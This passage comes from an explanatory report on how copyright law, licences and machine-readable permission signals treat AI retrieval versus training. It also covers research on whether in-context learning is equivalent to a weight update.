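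- its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original

Under the access test, an operator can infringe by making a copy that no user sees. If the newspaper puts the bridge article behind a paywall and a chatbot gets around it, the operator infringes even if the chatbot answers only "The bridge is closed." Under the expression test, a chatbot that fetches the article from an open page and reports the closure and the cracks has used only facts. But a chatbot that follows the article paragraph by paragraph in slightly different words may infringe, because Szpunar does not treat paraphrase as a defence in itself.

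A chatbot would generally infringe the separate right of making available to the public only if it systematically reused an article's expression in its answers to users who ask about the article. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible for infringing uses if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. The second condition gives a provider a reason to test its chatbot's answers for copied wording. But as Cornelißen notes, Szpunar did not specify which measures would be enough.

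He also rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their pages open have agreed to this use. The bots that collect pages for Google's chatbot also collect them for its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them may lose its place in the search results. On 19 November he took a related position in a dispute over Belgian law. *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises his view that when an internet service reuses an article the publisher has already put online, the reuse is a separate act within the publisher's exclusive right. This view greatly weakens Google's argument that the articles were already open to everyone.

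Even so, Like Company would probably lose on its dolphin example. According to Rijo, Szpunar thought the answer did not appear to meet the test for infringement. A largely invented answer reuses very little of the article's expression. The inventions may harm the publisher's reputation, but Article 15 was not written to prevent that kind of harm.

The expression test also leaves a gap that matters more to most publishers, because Szpunar's approach protects a newspaper's wording much better than its income. Like Company earns advertising revenue in proportion to its visitors. A resident who only wants to know why the bridge is closed can stop reading after one accurate sentence, and the newspaper loses the visit but has no claim. This follows from keeping facts free. A right that covered such answers would also apply to a radio presenter who read the article and told listeners about the bridge.

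His opinion does not bind the Court, and the judges are still deliberating. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* records no judgment after the opinion. Once the Court rules, the Hungarian court will have to apply the judgment to the facts.

### The United States and Japan

The U.S. Copyright Office was more critical of retrieval than of training in its 2025 study. PPC Land's *US Copyright Office releases major AI training report amid intensifying copyright debate* reports that the Office sees copying when an operator copies works into a retrieval database, or when a system copies them from outside sources while generating an answer. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training* explains that this can be prima facie infringement, in which case the operator needs a defence such as fair use. The Office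 thinks training a general model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative. Retrieval selects particular works to improve a particular answer, and Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny* reports that the Office considers this less likely to be transformative where the answers summarise or abridge those works.

If a chatbot fetches the open page with the bridge article and reports only the facts, Szpunar would find no infringement. The Copyright Office would agree that the facts are free to use, but the operator would still have to justify the copy it made to get them. The Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS may make that harder for news chatbots, because the court looked at whether the finished product served the same purpose as the original. A chatbot that answers questions about today's news has a purpose close to a newspaper's.

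Two groups of lawsuits are testing these ideas. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, The Atlantic and the Guardian, sued Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, in New York in February 2025. They complain about training and about answers that copy their articles or replace them with close summaries. Cohere argued that its summaries repeated only facts. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon let the claim over the summaries go ahead, because the publishers had plausibly alleged that the summaries also copied the articles' expression and structure. Her distinction is close to Szpunar's expression test. The parties have since been gathering evidence. According to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*, a magistrate judge has ordered the publishers to hand over their newsrooms' policies on using AI.

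Perplexity's main business is retrieval: it runs an "answer engine" that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Dow Jones and the New York Post sued it in October 2024, and The New York Times in December 2025. CNN has also sued, over stories, videos and images. Perplexity has asked the judge to narrow CNN's case significantly, and Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports the company's argument that it cannot be liable for automated responses to users' prompts. American courts usually require some deliberate act by the person who makes a copy. In a 2008 case about a remote video recorder, an appeals court in New York found that the customer who pressed "record", not the cable company, had made the copy. The comparison fits a user who pastes in an article and asks for it back, but it is much weaker when the user asks a general question and Perplexity's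 software chooses which pages to fetch. Under Szpunar's liability test, a company whose whole service is retelling retrieved pages would have trouble denying that this use is part of its business model.

Japanese law settles part of the question earlier, when the operator builds its database. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which covers most training, lets people use works for purposes such as data analysis, as long as nobody is meant to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings that the works express. Article 47-5 lets search and analysis services show small parts of works along with their results, and make the copies they need in preparation. Both articles exclude uses that unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The Agency for Cultural Affairs' 2024 guidance, *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*, applies these articles to retrieval. Under the guidance, an operator that builds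 a database to output some of the works' creative expression cannot rely on Article 30-4. It may rely on Article 47-5 if the output is minor and incidental to the result, but otherwise it needs permission.

Under that guidance, an operator that copies the bridge article only to report facts from it could still fall under Article 30-4. One that shows a sentence with a link would rely on Article 47-5, and one that retells the whole story would need a licence. The guidance does not bind judges. Some will soon have to consider the same provisions, because three of Japan's largest newspapers, the Yomiuri, the Nikkei and the Asahi, sued Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025.

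### Is retrieval easier to license?

*A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?*, a post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, gives an economic reason to treat retrieval and training separately. A retrieval system can record which article it fetched, and each answer is a separate transaction that could carry a payment. Publishers can also withhold their articles with paywalls and other controls. In training, by contrast, one article among billions adds too little value to measure, and a developer trains each model only once. The post concludes that licences suit retrieval, while payment for training would have to be more like a levy shared among rightsholders. It adds that most known licensing deals involve retrieval.

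The argument about tracing is only partly right, because a log can prove that a system put the bridge article in the context but not that the model used it. The dolphin answer came after a request for one named article, yet most of its details came from somewhere else. Citations are also unreliable. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) checked four early services and found that their citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in their answers. Current systems may do much better, but even perfect citations would leave a problem when several sources report the same news. If five websites report the closure and the system fetches all five, removing all of them would change the answer, but removing any one might not.

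A contract can avoid this by charging for each fetch and ignoring influence. The newspaper would get the same small fee whether the model used one sentence of the article or all of it. Retrieval has a clear advantage over training here, because both sides can count fetches without having to explain what happened inside the model.

A bigger difficulty is that a traceable use may still need no licence. Under Szpunar's tests, an operator may fetch an open page and report its facts for free, even if its logs record the fetch accurately. In a Google-funded study, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) go further, arguing that summaries that paraphrase an article within "very short extracts" fall outside Article 15. Publishers could still sell what is not free under the law, such as articles behind a paywall, faster access, clean archives or permission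 to quote at length.

The post is less convincing on training. Buyers often pay for a collection without knowing what each item in it is worth, as libraries do when they subscribe to a package of journals. Szpunar himself observed that a market for training licences already exists. Anthropic's settlement with authors came to about $3,000 per book, and nobody measured what each book had contributed to a model. The money was compensation for pirated copies, so the amount is weak evidence of a fair price, but the settlement shows that parties can agree on a flat rate. Some training collections are also obviously valuable to a particular buyer, as Westlaw's headnotes were to ROSS, and a single owner held all of the headnotes.

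Publishers may not be able to get a good price for retrieval. Szpunar wrote that his approach would leave them in a "strong bargaining position", because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 claims about the market in the opinion. Eighteen of them cite no source. None cites a competition authority, although five authorities have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020, and the European Commission had been investigating the same conduct for eleven months. Schrepel accepts that an assumption can be correct without a citation, but he objects mainly to the one about bargaining. A publisher that blocks Google's bots may disappear from the search engine that brings in most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another. Szpunar himself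 had relied on the publisher's risk of disappearing from search when he rejected implied consent.

Schrepel's objection is strongest for news that many outlets report. If the regional newspaper is the only one that sent a reporter to the bridge, a chatbot cannot simply use another publisher's report. But blocking would still lose the newspaper search traffic for all its stories. Governments can help a little. In the Belgian case, Szpunar would let a country supervise negotiations and make internet services disclose the information publishers need to work out a price. But publishers must remain free to refuse or to give their work away, and either side may walk away without a contract. These measures would therefore not do much for a publisher that is in a weak position because it cannot walk away.

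Licensing also has drawbacks for everyone else. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" in which non-European multinationals supply AI as a service. It doubted that this would resolve the questions of creators' consent and how to divide the revenue. Small developers and universities usually can't sign contracts with hundreds of publishers, as a large company can. Szpunar's expression test limits that risk by requiring no licence for factual answers, but this also leaves publishers with less to sell.

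### Keeping disputed documents out of the shared weights

Some researchers have tried to use the difference between weights and stored text to reduce legal risk. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, trained a model with 1.3 billion weights only on public-domain and openly licensed text. They put riskier material, such as copyrighted books and news, in a separate store that the model could search while it was running. In one version, the store holds an embedding for each position in a text together with the token that came next. The system finds the stored positions most similar to the current one, turns their next tokens into probabilities, and mixes these with the model's own:

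p(next token) = λ × p(store) + (1 − λ) × p(model)

Suppose λ is 0.3 and the text so far is a sentence about who found the cracks in the bridge. The model alone gives the engineer's name a probability of 0.01%, and the store, which contains the bridge article, gives it 80%. The mixed probability is about 24%. If the operator deletes the article at the newspaper's request, the probability falls back to about 0.01% on the next run.

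Without the store, SILO was poor at predicting kinds of text that its open training data lacked. Adding the store closed 90% of the gap between SILO and a similar model trained on a broader collection that included a lot of copyrighted material. The researchers measured how well SILO predicted text, which is easier than using a document to reason. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) later found in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* that this way of mixing probabilities helped with recalling facts but not with reasoning. SILO moved disputed works out of training and into retrieval because deletion and attribution are easier there, but the Copyright Office now considers retrieval harder to defend as fair use than training when the answers summarise the works.

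FlexOlmo takes another approach, which lets owners contribute to a model without sharing their text. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), at the Allen Institute for AI, built it as a mixture of experts, a model that contains several alternative blocks of weights and a small "router" that chooses among them for each token. A newspaper would take a copy of a public model, freeze it, and train one new expert beside it on its own archive. It would then share the expert but not the articles. Other owners would do the same separately. Because the experts are all trained against the same frozen model, they can work together without joint training.

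The researchers tested the design with seven datasets that stood in for private collections, including news, creative writing and code. Across 31 tasks, the combined model scored 41% better on average than the public model alone, and about 10% better than earlier ways of merging separately trained models. The largest version had 37 billion weights. Like any trained weights, an expert can memorise text, so sharing one could expose some of its training data. When the researchers tried to extract documents from one of the contributed datasets, they recovered fewer than 1% of those they sampled.

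FlexOlmo counts as training, because the newspaper's articles change weights. But the operator can still remove the newspaper's contribution by switching off one expert, because no other weights were trained on the archive. Easy removal is therefore not unique to retrieval. It depends on whether the developer kept each owner's contribution separate from the start, and on how small the separate parts are. A database operator can delete the bridge article and keep the rest of the archive, while the newspaper would have to withdraw or retrain its whole expert to remove that article from FlexOlmo.

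## Permission signals and licences that separate one use from another

Suppose the newspaper would allow the bridge article to appear in search results, refuse to let anyone train on it, and let chatbots retrieve it for a fee. The robots.txt file, which websites have used since the 1990s, can't set different terms for each of these uses. Several newer systems can, but they classify uses differently from one another, and none of their signals can force a crawler to comply.

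### What robots.txt controls

Robots.txt is a plain text file at a fixed address on a website. A crawler that follows the convention downloads it first, finds the lines addressed to its own name or to all crawlers, and skips the pages they disallow. These two lines tell Google's main crawler to stay out of an archive:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /archives/
```

A website's robots.txt file controls which crawlers may fetch a page. When Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, launched an extension to robots.txt, it pointed out that the file gives crawlers no instructions about what to do with the page afterwards (Cloudflare, 2025).

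Publishers can partly separate one use from another when a developer runs a different crawler for each purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic let websites block the crawlers that collect their training data, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), a Chinese trade news report. But if one crawler collects pages for several purposes, a publisher has to allow all of those uses or none.

### The same uses in four vocabularies

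The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on a common set of categories for AI usage preferences. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) is the September draft. Cloudflare's version, Content Signals, has been in use since September 2025. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) adds prices and other terms. The *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (RSL Collective, 2025) adopts Cloudflare's categories and adds to them.

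| Use | IETF draft | Content Signals | RSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | "Using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model" | "training or fine-tuning AI models" | Same as Content Signals |
| Retrieval | "Using an asset as input to a generative AI model", unless the user provides it directly | "inputting content into one or more AI models" | "Input into AI models", including for search summaries |
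| Storage for retrieval | No separate category | No separate category | "Inclusion in an AI system's internal index or retrieval database" |
| Search | An application whose main purpose is "to select assets and direct users to the location of those assets" | "building a search index and providing search results" | Same as Content Signals |

The fourth vocabulary, Google-Extended, has a single category that covers both training and retrieval. A publisher lists the name in robots.txt as if it were a crawler. Disallowing it tells Google not to use the publisher's pages for either purpose in Gemini and Google's other AI services outside search, but Googlebot still fetches the pages.

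None of the four has a separate category for fine-tuning. Content Signals and RSL explicitly include it in training, and the IETF definition covers it because fine-tuning changes weights. But the IETF category is limited to generative models, so it would probably not cover a non-generative system like ROSS's. Under the IETF draft, allowing search also allows training a model that works only inside the search application. A newspaper that refuses training but allows search would therefore still permit a search engine to train a ranking model on its articles.

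AI summaries in search results don't have their own category either. The IETF draft, Content Signals and RSL all exclude them from search and treat them as input to a model, so the newspaper can't use these categories to refuse summaries on a results page while allowing a chatbot to retrieve the same article. Cloudflare now uses the word "search" in two ways. *Your site, your rules*, in which Lee and Becker set out the company's new classes of bot in July 2026, describes search bots as collecting content "so it can answer questions about it later", which comes close to what the 2025 signal excludes from search.

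The IETF draft also doesn't settle what counts as a user providing a document directly. Pasting in the bridge article would count, but the working group has not decided whether giving only a link would. The answer would matter in a case such as Like Company v Google, where the user named a website and asked for one of its articles.

At a meeting in Zürich in October 2025, the IETF working group reorganised its categories around outputs instead of inputs, according to Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026). Keller and Thomson write that the categories now describe "concrete, observable outcomes". That suits search and summaries, which a publisher can see, but not training, which changes weights the publisher can't see. The group had aimed for a proposed standard by August 2026, according to the IETF's tracking page, *AI Preferences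 (aipref)*, but the September draft still carries a warning that the definitions lack consensus.

### One file for the bridge article

With the tools that already exist, the newspaper could publish this robots.txt file:

```
License: ADDRESS-OF-LICENCE-FILE

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no
Allow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The first line points to an RSL licence, whose main part could look like this:

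```
<content url="/">
  <license>
    <permits type="usage">search</permits>
    <payment type="free"/>
  </license>
  <license>
    <permits type="usage">ai-input ai-index</permits>
    <prohibits type="usage">ai-train</prohibits>
    <payment type="use">
      <amount currency="USD">0.01</amount>
    </payment>
  </license>
</content>
```

A crawler that supports only the original robots.txt convention reads "Allow" and fetches the article. One that supports Content Signals also reads that it may use the article for search but not for AI answers or training. One that supports RSL opens the licence, which offers permission for retrieval, including storing a copy, at one cent per answer.

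The newspaper sets the ai-input signal to "no" even though it sells retrieval under licence, because Content Signals can only express "yes" or "no". Keller and Thomson expect a specific agreement to override a general preference in their own system, and it makes sense for the licence to override the signal here too. If the newspaper left out the ai-input signal, it would neither grant nor restrict retrieval. Cloudflare left it out for the 3.8 million domains whose robots.txt files it manages. It set search to "yes" and training to "no", but said it didn't want to guess what its customers thought about AI input. In July 2026 it came close to guessing when it added a signal that allows indexing, excerpts and links but not summaries.

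With the last two lines of the robots.txt file, the newspaper refuses Google permission to train, but it also keeps the article out of Gemini's answers. The newspaper wants to sell retrieval to Gemini while refusing training, so it would need a separate agreement with Google.

### What crawlers do with the instructions

A crawler can read the file and take the article anyway unless something blocks it. Keller and Thomson warn that "preferences are not a security mechanism", and Cloudflare advises publishers to combine its signals with software that blocks bots. RSL has an optional system that requires a crawler to obtain a digital token before it can access a page.

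In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) measured how often bots comply with robots.txt. For 40 days, they tracked 130 self-identified bots on a university's websites and varied the file's instructions. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. This is useful evidence about fetching, but one institution's logs can't give a rate for the whole web, and bots that hide their identity may comply less often.

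Compliance with the newer signals is much harder to check. If a crawler fetches the bridge article for search, as the file permits, the newspaper's log looks the same whether or not the operator later trains on the article. When Cloudflare launched Content Signals, Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare offers way to block AI Overviews* noted that it was unclear whether Google would follow them.

A signal may have legal effect even if a crawler ignores it. Cloudflare's standard text declares every refusal a reservation of rights under the EU's text and data mining exception, and Szpunar's opinion in Like Company would require developers to respect machine-readable opt-outs. The text also says that anyone who accesses the site agrees to its terms. That claim is weaker because Cloudflare puts the terms in comment lines, which it acknowledges bots ignore. A court might not accept that an operator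 agreed to terms its software never processed.

### Google's single crawler

Google uses one crawler, Googlebot, to collect pages for its ordinary search results and for the AI features that appear with them, AI Overviews (generated summaries above the links) and AI Mode (longer answers). A publisher that blocks Googlebot to refuse the AI features therefore also loses its place in search. RSL Collective calls this a "binary choice" in its *Written evidence (AIC0023)* to the UK Parliament.

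The *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, issued by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on 3 June 2026, requires Google to let publishers withhold pages from training and from "grounding", the CMA's word for retrieval. The order applies to what Google's AI services show people in the UK, both in search and outside it. Google may not lower publishers in the ordinary search results for refusing, or get around a refusal by acquiring the same pages elsewhere, but it may use open datasets that others have collected legally. The order took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until March 2027 to provide a control for individual pages.

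Publishers asked for separate controls over training, grounding and fine-tuning. Google objected that they could then "free-ride" by allowing grounding, which keeps their traffic, while refusing the training that makes AI products possible. This is a real collective problem, because a model would be worse if every publisher refused. But a publisher whose article supplies the facts for an answer is contributing something, and Google can pay for training material that publishers won't give away. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) also declined to require a control for every use, but for different reasons. The CMA thought that too many controls within search would confuse publishers, and it saw no evidence that Google-Extended, which applies outside search, needed to be split.

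Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, Google-Extended should cover all training, including for search features, plus grounding outside search. A different control should cover grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode. A newspaper could therefore refuse training and still appear in AI Overviews, but not in Gemini's answers. Newstex's *What the CMA's new Google rules mean for content licensing* quotes the Professional Publishers Association's complaint that one control covers crawling, training and grounding, which applies more to Gemini than to search.

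The CMA's original proposal did not cover fine-tuning for search features. Publishers warned that if they refused to let Google use their pages for grounding, it could fine-tune on those pages instead, so the final order treats fine-tuning as training. Fine-tuning would be a poor way to keep a model up to date with the day's news, but it could still help the model absorb older reporting or a publisher's style.

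Some publishers wanted Google to use different crawlers for different purposes, which would have let them see from their own logs which crawler had taken which page. The CMA found this too costly. Googlebot made up about half of all web crawling in May 2025, and even a small cost for each website would add up if a second crawler repeated its work. The CMA also thought it could monitor the controls about as easily as separate crawlers. But a Googlebot visit looks the same to publishers under any setting, so they have to trust Google's compliance reports and the CMA's checks.

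Cloudflare put pressure on Google directly. Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026 the company would classify mixed crawlers such as Googlebot by all their purposes, and block them for customers who block training. Customers could opt out of the change. Publishers had wanted to keep their articles out of Google's training without disappearing from its search results, but those that kept the block would lose their place in search.

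In 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode. CBINEWS reports that the investigation also covers training on YouTube videos. It was still under way when Szpunar gave his opinion in November 2026.

Google says it will offer the search controls worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*), but publishers have been cautious. In November, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that some wanted to see how many readers the AI features sent them before opting out. The CMA required Google to provide those figures by 3 December. Other publishers may have given up the choice by contract. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google* (Tobitt, 2026) reported new Google deals that bar publishers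 from opting out of AI indexing, and the CMA's notes allow Google to negotiate over the use of its controls.

### What a licence charges for

RSL has separate fees for crawling, use in an answer and training. Suppose a chatbot company crawls the bridge article once a day for 30 days and uses it in 3,000 answers. At 1.5 cents, the example price in the RSL Collective specification, a crawling fee would earn the newspaper 45 cents and a use fee $45. A use fee depends on the company's records, so RSL lets publishers require usage reports. The use fee is due only when an article "contributes" to an answer, which is harder to prove than a crawl.

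A developer owes the training fee each time it trains on the article. If it trains one model and runs it for three years, the newspaper gets one payment, however many questions the model answers.

Published licensing deals also distinguish training from inference-time use. In November 2024, HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book to let a technology company train on their work for three years, and the publisher would keep another $2,500. In August 2025, Perplexity introduced Comet Plus, a subscription that gives publishers 80% of its revenue, based partly on how often Perplexity cites their articles. The New York Times licensed both uses to Amazon in May 2025, allowing it to train its models on the newspaper's articles and show summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa. The Wall Street Journal reported a combined price of $20 million to $25 million a year, which doesn't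 show how much Amazon pays for each use.

### When permission ends

A crawler may rely on an RSL licence for the period the publisher sets, or for 30 days if the publisher sets none, before checking it again. Suppose a newspaper that sets no period withdraws permission to retrieve an article on 1 March. A company that checked the licence earlier that day could keep using the article until 31 March, after which its system has to stop retrieving it. A carefully drafted contract would also require the company to delete the stored text and the embeddings.

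Withdrawing permission for training changes much less. The developer has to leave the article out of its next training run, but the existing model stays the same. The CMA accepted the same limit for publishers' refusals and does not require Google to remove pages already in its search models. Google told the regulator that removing them was not feasible, but that it could keep refused pages out of future fine-tuning.

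A training licence with an end date needs a clause covering models already trained on the work. Without one, the developer may be able to stop training on a book after three years and keep almost all the benefit. A publisher could demand that the developer retire the model, but few developers would risk a whole model over one book. The publisher could more realistically charge for the life of each model and let the end date apply only to new training.

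## In-context learning: is a prompt equivalent to a weight update?

The licence in the newspaper's example file permits retrieval and prohibits training. A developer could object that the two are equivalent. Researchers at Google have proved that placing a document in a model's context changes its next output exactly as a particular change to its weights would. A rule that permits one and prohibits the other would then treat identical behaviour differently, based only on how an engineer produced it.

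The proof is sound, and later work has extended it to the designs behind most current models. But it covers one output at a time. The equivalent weight change differs for each question, and the computer never makes that change.

### A patch that stands in for a document

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from the other tokens in the context and produces a vector, or list of numbers, for the current token. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes that vector, first multiplying it by a table of weights. The MLP receives only this vector, so within a block a document in the context can affect the MLP's output only by changing the vector.

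Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that a change to the table can have the same effect as the change to the vector. For a simplified block, the change is:

ΔW = (W·δA) · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

- x is the query token, here the last token of the resident's question.
- Y is the part of the context to replace, such as the bridge article. It determines δA.
- W is the first table of weights in the MLP.
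- A(x) is the vector that the attention layer produces for x without Y.
- δA is the difference Y makes: the vector with Y minus the vector without it.
- A(x)ᵀ is A(x) written as a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of its squared entries.
- ΔW is the patch, the amount to add to W.

To see why this works, multiply the patch by A(x). The row A(x)ᵀ times the column A(x) is ‖A(x)‖², which cancels the denominator and leaves W·δA. Therefore:

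(W + ΔW)·A(x) = W·A(x) + W·δA = W·(A(x) + δA)

The right-hand side is what the MLP computes when the article is in the context. Everything after this step is the same, so the block's output is the same too. The only condition is that A(x) is not all zeros.

The patch has rank 1, meaning it is one column multiplied by one row. In a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, such a patch can change all million entries, but 2,000 numbers are enough to describe it. Many other patches would produce the same output, and the formula gives the smallest, measured by the sum of the squared changes. In a full transformer, part of the attention output also bypasses the MLP, so each block needs a second correction, a vector added at the end.

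### What happens when the question changes

A block with vectors of only two numbers is enough to show how the patch works and where it fails. Suppose the first weight table doubles the first number and triples the second:

W = [[2, 0], [0, 3]]

For the question "Why is the bridge closed?", suppose the attention layer produces (1, 0) without the article and (1, 1) with it. The difference, δA, is (0, 1), and W·δA is (0, 3). Since ‖A(x)‖² is 1, the patch is:

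ΔW = [[0, 0], [3, 0]]

The original weights turn (1, 1) into (2, 3) when the article is in the context, and the patched weights turn (1, 0) into the same output without the article.

A second resident asks who found the cracks. For this question, the attention layer produces (0, 1) without the article and (1, 1) with it, so the right result is again (2, 3). With the patch from the first question, the model gives (0, 3), the same result as the unpatched model without the article. A patch made with this formula doesn't change W's output for any vector at right angles to the one used to compute the patch, and (0, 1) is at right angles to (1, 0). The second question needs its own patch, [[0, 2], [0, 0]].

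Adding the two patches gives a single table that produces the correct output for both questions. But if a third question produces (1, 1) without the article and (1, 2) with it, the combined patch gives (4, 6) instead of the correct (2, 6). Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, so one table can give the correct output for many more questions, but people can ask far more than that. Dherin and colleagues conclude that in general no single fixed weight change can represent a context exactly.

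The model also has to process the article before the patch can be calculated, because δA depends on the attention output with the article in the context. Dherin and colleagues describe the patched version as a computation "never performed on the hardware". The two computations are functionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output for the same input.

### Tests on larger models

Computers round numbers, so an identity that is exact on paper can break down after many layers. Dherin and colleagues tested their identity on a ten-layer transformer trained to solve linear regression problems by working out a numerical rule from examples in the context. Across 100 test problems, replacing the context with the matching weight update changed the layers' outputs by only about a millionth.

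That model was tiny and did not process language. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the theorem to every token position and to a more realistic type of block, and found that each position has its own patch. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended it to designs including those of Llama, Mistral and Google's Gemma.

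Goldwaser and colleagues tested their version on a Gemma 3 model with one billion weights. They asked it for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. For each token of the answer, they calculated a new set of patches to replace both the prompt and the words written so far, then ran the patched model without either. At 32-bit precision, it produced the same token as the original model every time. At the lower precision common in commercial systems, agreement fell to 87.5%, because the formula for this model's design divides by numbers close to zero. A more stable formula restored agreement to 100%. The method also worked when the context included a picture.

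These results strongly support the theorem, but they also show that each set of patches works for only one token, so a 200-token answer about the bridge would need 200 sets. Goldwaser and colleagues add that the existence of a patch doesn't show that the model internally runs a learning procedure to produce it.

### Is the model training itself?

An older and stronger claim is that a model does carry out such a procedure. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one simplified attention layer can reproduce a step of gradient descent.

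Suppose the context pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the task is to predict what goes with 3. A very small model predicts y = wx, with w starting at zero. For squared error, one training step on both examples increases w by the learning rate times the average of x × y. That average is (1×2 + 2×4)/2 = 5, so with a learning rate of 0.4 the new w is 2 and the prediction for 3 is 6. An attention layer can make the same prediction without changing w. It multiplies each example's x by the new x, which gives 3 and 6, uses these as attention weights on the answers 2 and 4, and adds the results to get 30. Multiplying by 0.4 and dividing by the number of examples gives 6.

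Von Oswald and colleagues trained simplified transformers on regression problems and found that the models often arrived at this solution by themselves. The researchers had removed softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into proportions, and they expected their findings to explain only part of in-context learning.

Dai and colleagues (2023) went further and reported that full GPT-style language models process examples in a prompt much as if someone had fine-tuned them on those examples. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison and found problems with the measurements. One score measured whether prompting and fine-tuning moved the attention outputs in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same. Because of how Dai and colleagues had scaled the vectors, two unrelated random changes could score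 0.25. With the scaling fixed, a trained model scored 0.05 on a set of film reviews, while a model with random weights, which can't learn from context, scored 0.09. On a second measure, which compared where the model directs its attention, the trained model did better than the random one on some datasets but not on others.

Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that in a forward pass, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, while in fine-tuning the change to an early layer also depends on later ones. When they altered gradient descent to remove this dependence, the average score rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

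Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested the claim on the seven-billion-weight version of Llama. The order of examples makes no difference when a training program averages the error over a batch of them. Order did matter when the researchers put eight examples in a prompt, and more so than in versions of gradient descent that process examples one after another. They also noted that von Oswald and colleagues' construction requires some tables of weights to be more than 99.99% zeros, which Llama's are not.

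These findings don't contradict the theorem. Shen and colleagues define equivalence as one updated set of weights that matches the prompted model on every question, while Dherin and colleagues allow a new patch for each question. Dherin and colleagues describe their patches as a kind of gradient descent, and in a one-layer regression model the patches pointed in much the same direction as real fine-tuning. But they acknowledge that any series of additions to the weights can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen error, so the description alone proves little.

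Most of the evidence that a prompt is equivalent to a weight update comes from models built to do regression. The evidence against it comes from models that are small and old by current standards, and it does not rule out a looser resemblance. Even a perfect resemblance would matter less to a regulator than it might seem, because a model that ran gradient descent inside a forward pass would still have its original weights at the end.

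### What a model can do with a fact

If prompting and fine-tuning were interchangeable in practice, a model could use a fact equally well whichever way it received it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its context or through fine-tuning.

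One dataset described fictional celebrities. For example, the model might learn that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time", always with the name first. The researchers gave the model the description and had it choose among four names, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. With the whole dataset in its context, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning on 3,600 examples, it scored close to zero, well below chance, because it always chose names it had been trained to produce at the end of a sentence.

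The gap was smaller on another dataset, an artificial one that described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents, with nonsense in place of the real words. Context helped only a little with reworded facts, much more with reversed facts and logical deductions, and hardly at all when the model knew only one fact about a category and had to infer the rest. A smaller version of Gemini sometimes did worse with the documents in its context than after fine-tuning.

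Which method works better also depends on the number of examples. In a test with invented rules for rewriting mathematical expressions, in-context learning worked better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but adding more hardly helped it, while fine-tuning kept improving. Similarly, when Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to sort news stories by topic, its accuracy rose from 42% with eight examples to 69% with 512.

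Fine-tuning can make up much of the difference if the developer adds the right material to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents in context and write rephrasings, reversals and deductions, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on this larger set often did better than putting the original documents in context. Part of the advantage of context therefore came from when the model worked out the implications of a fact, and a developer can have it do this before training.

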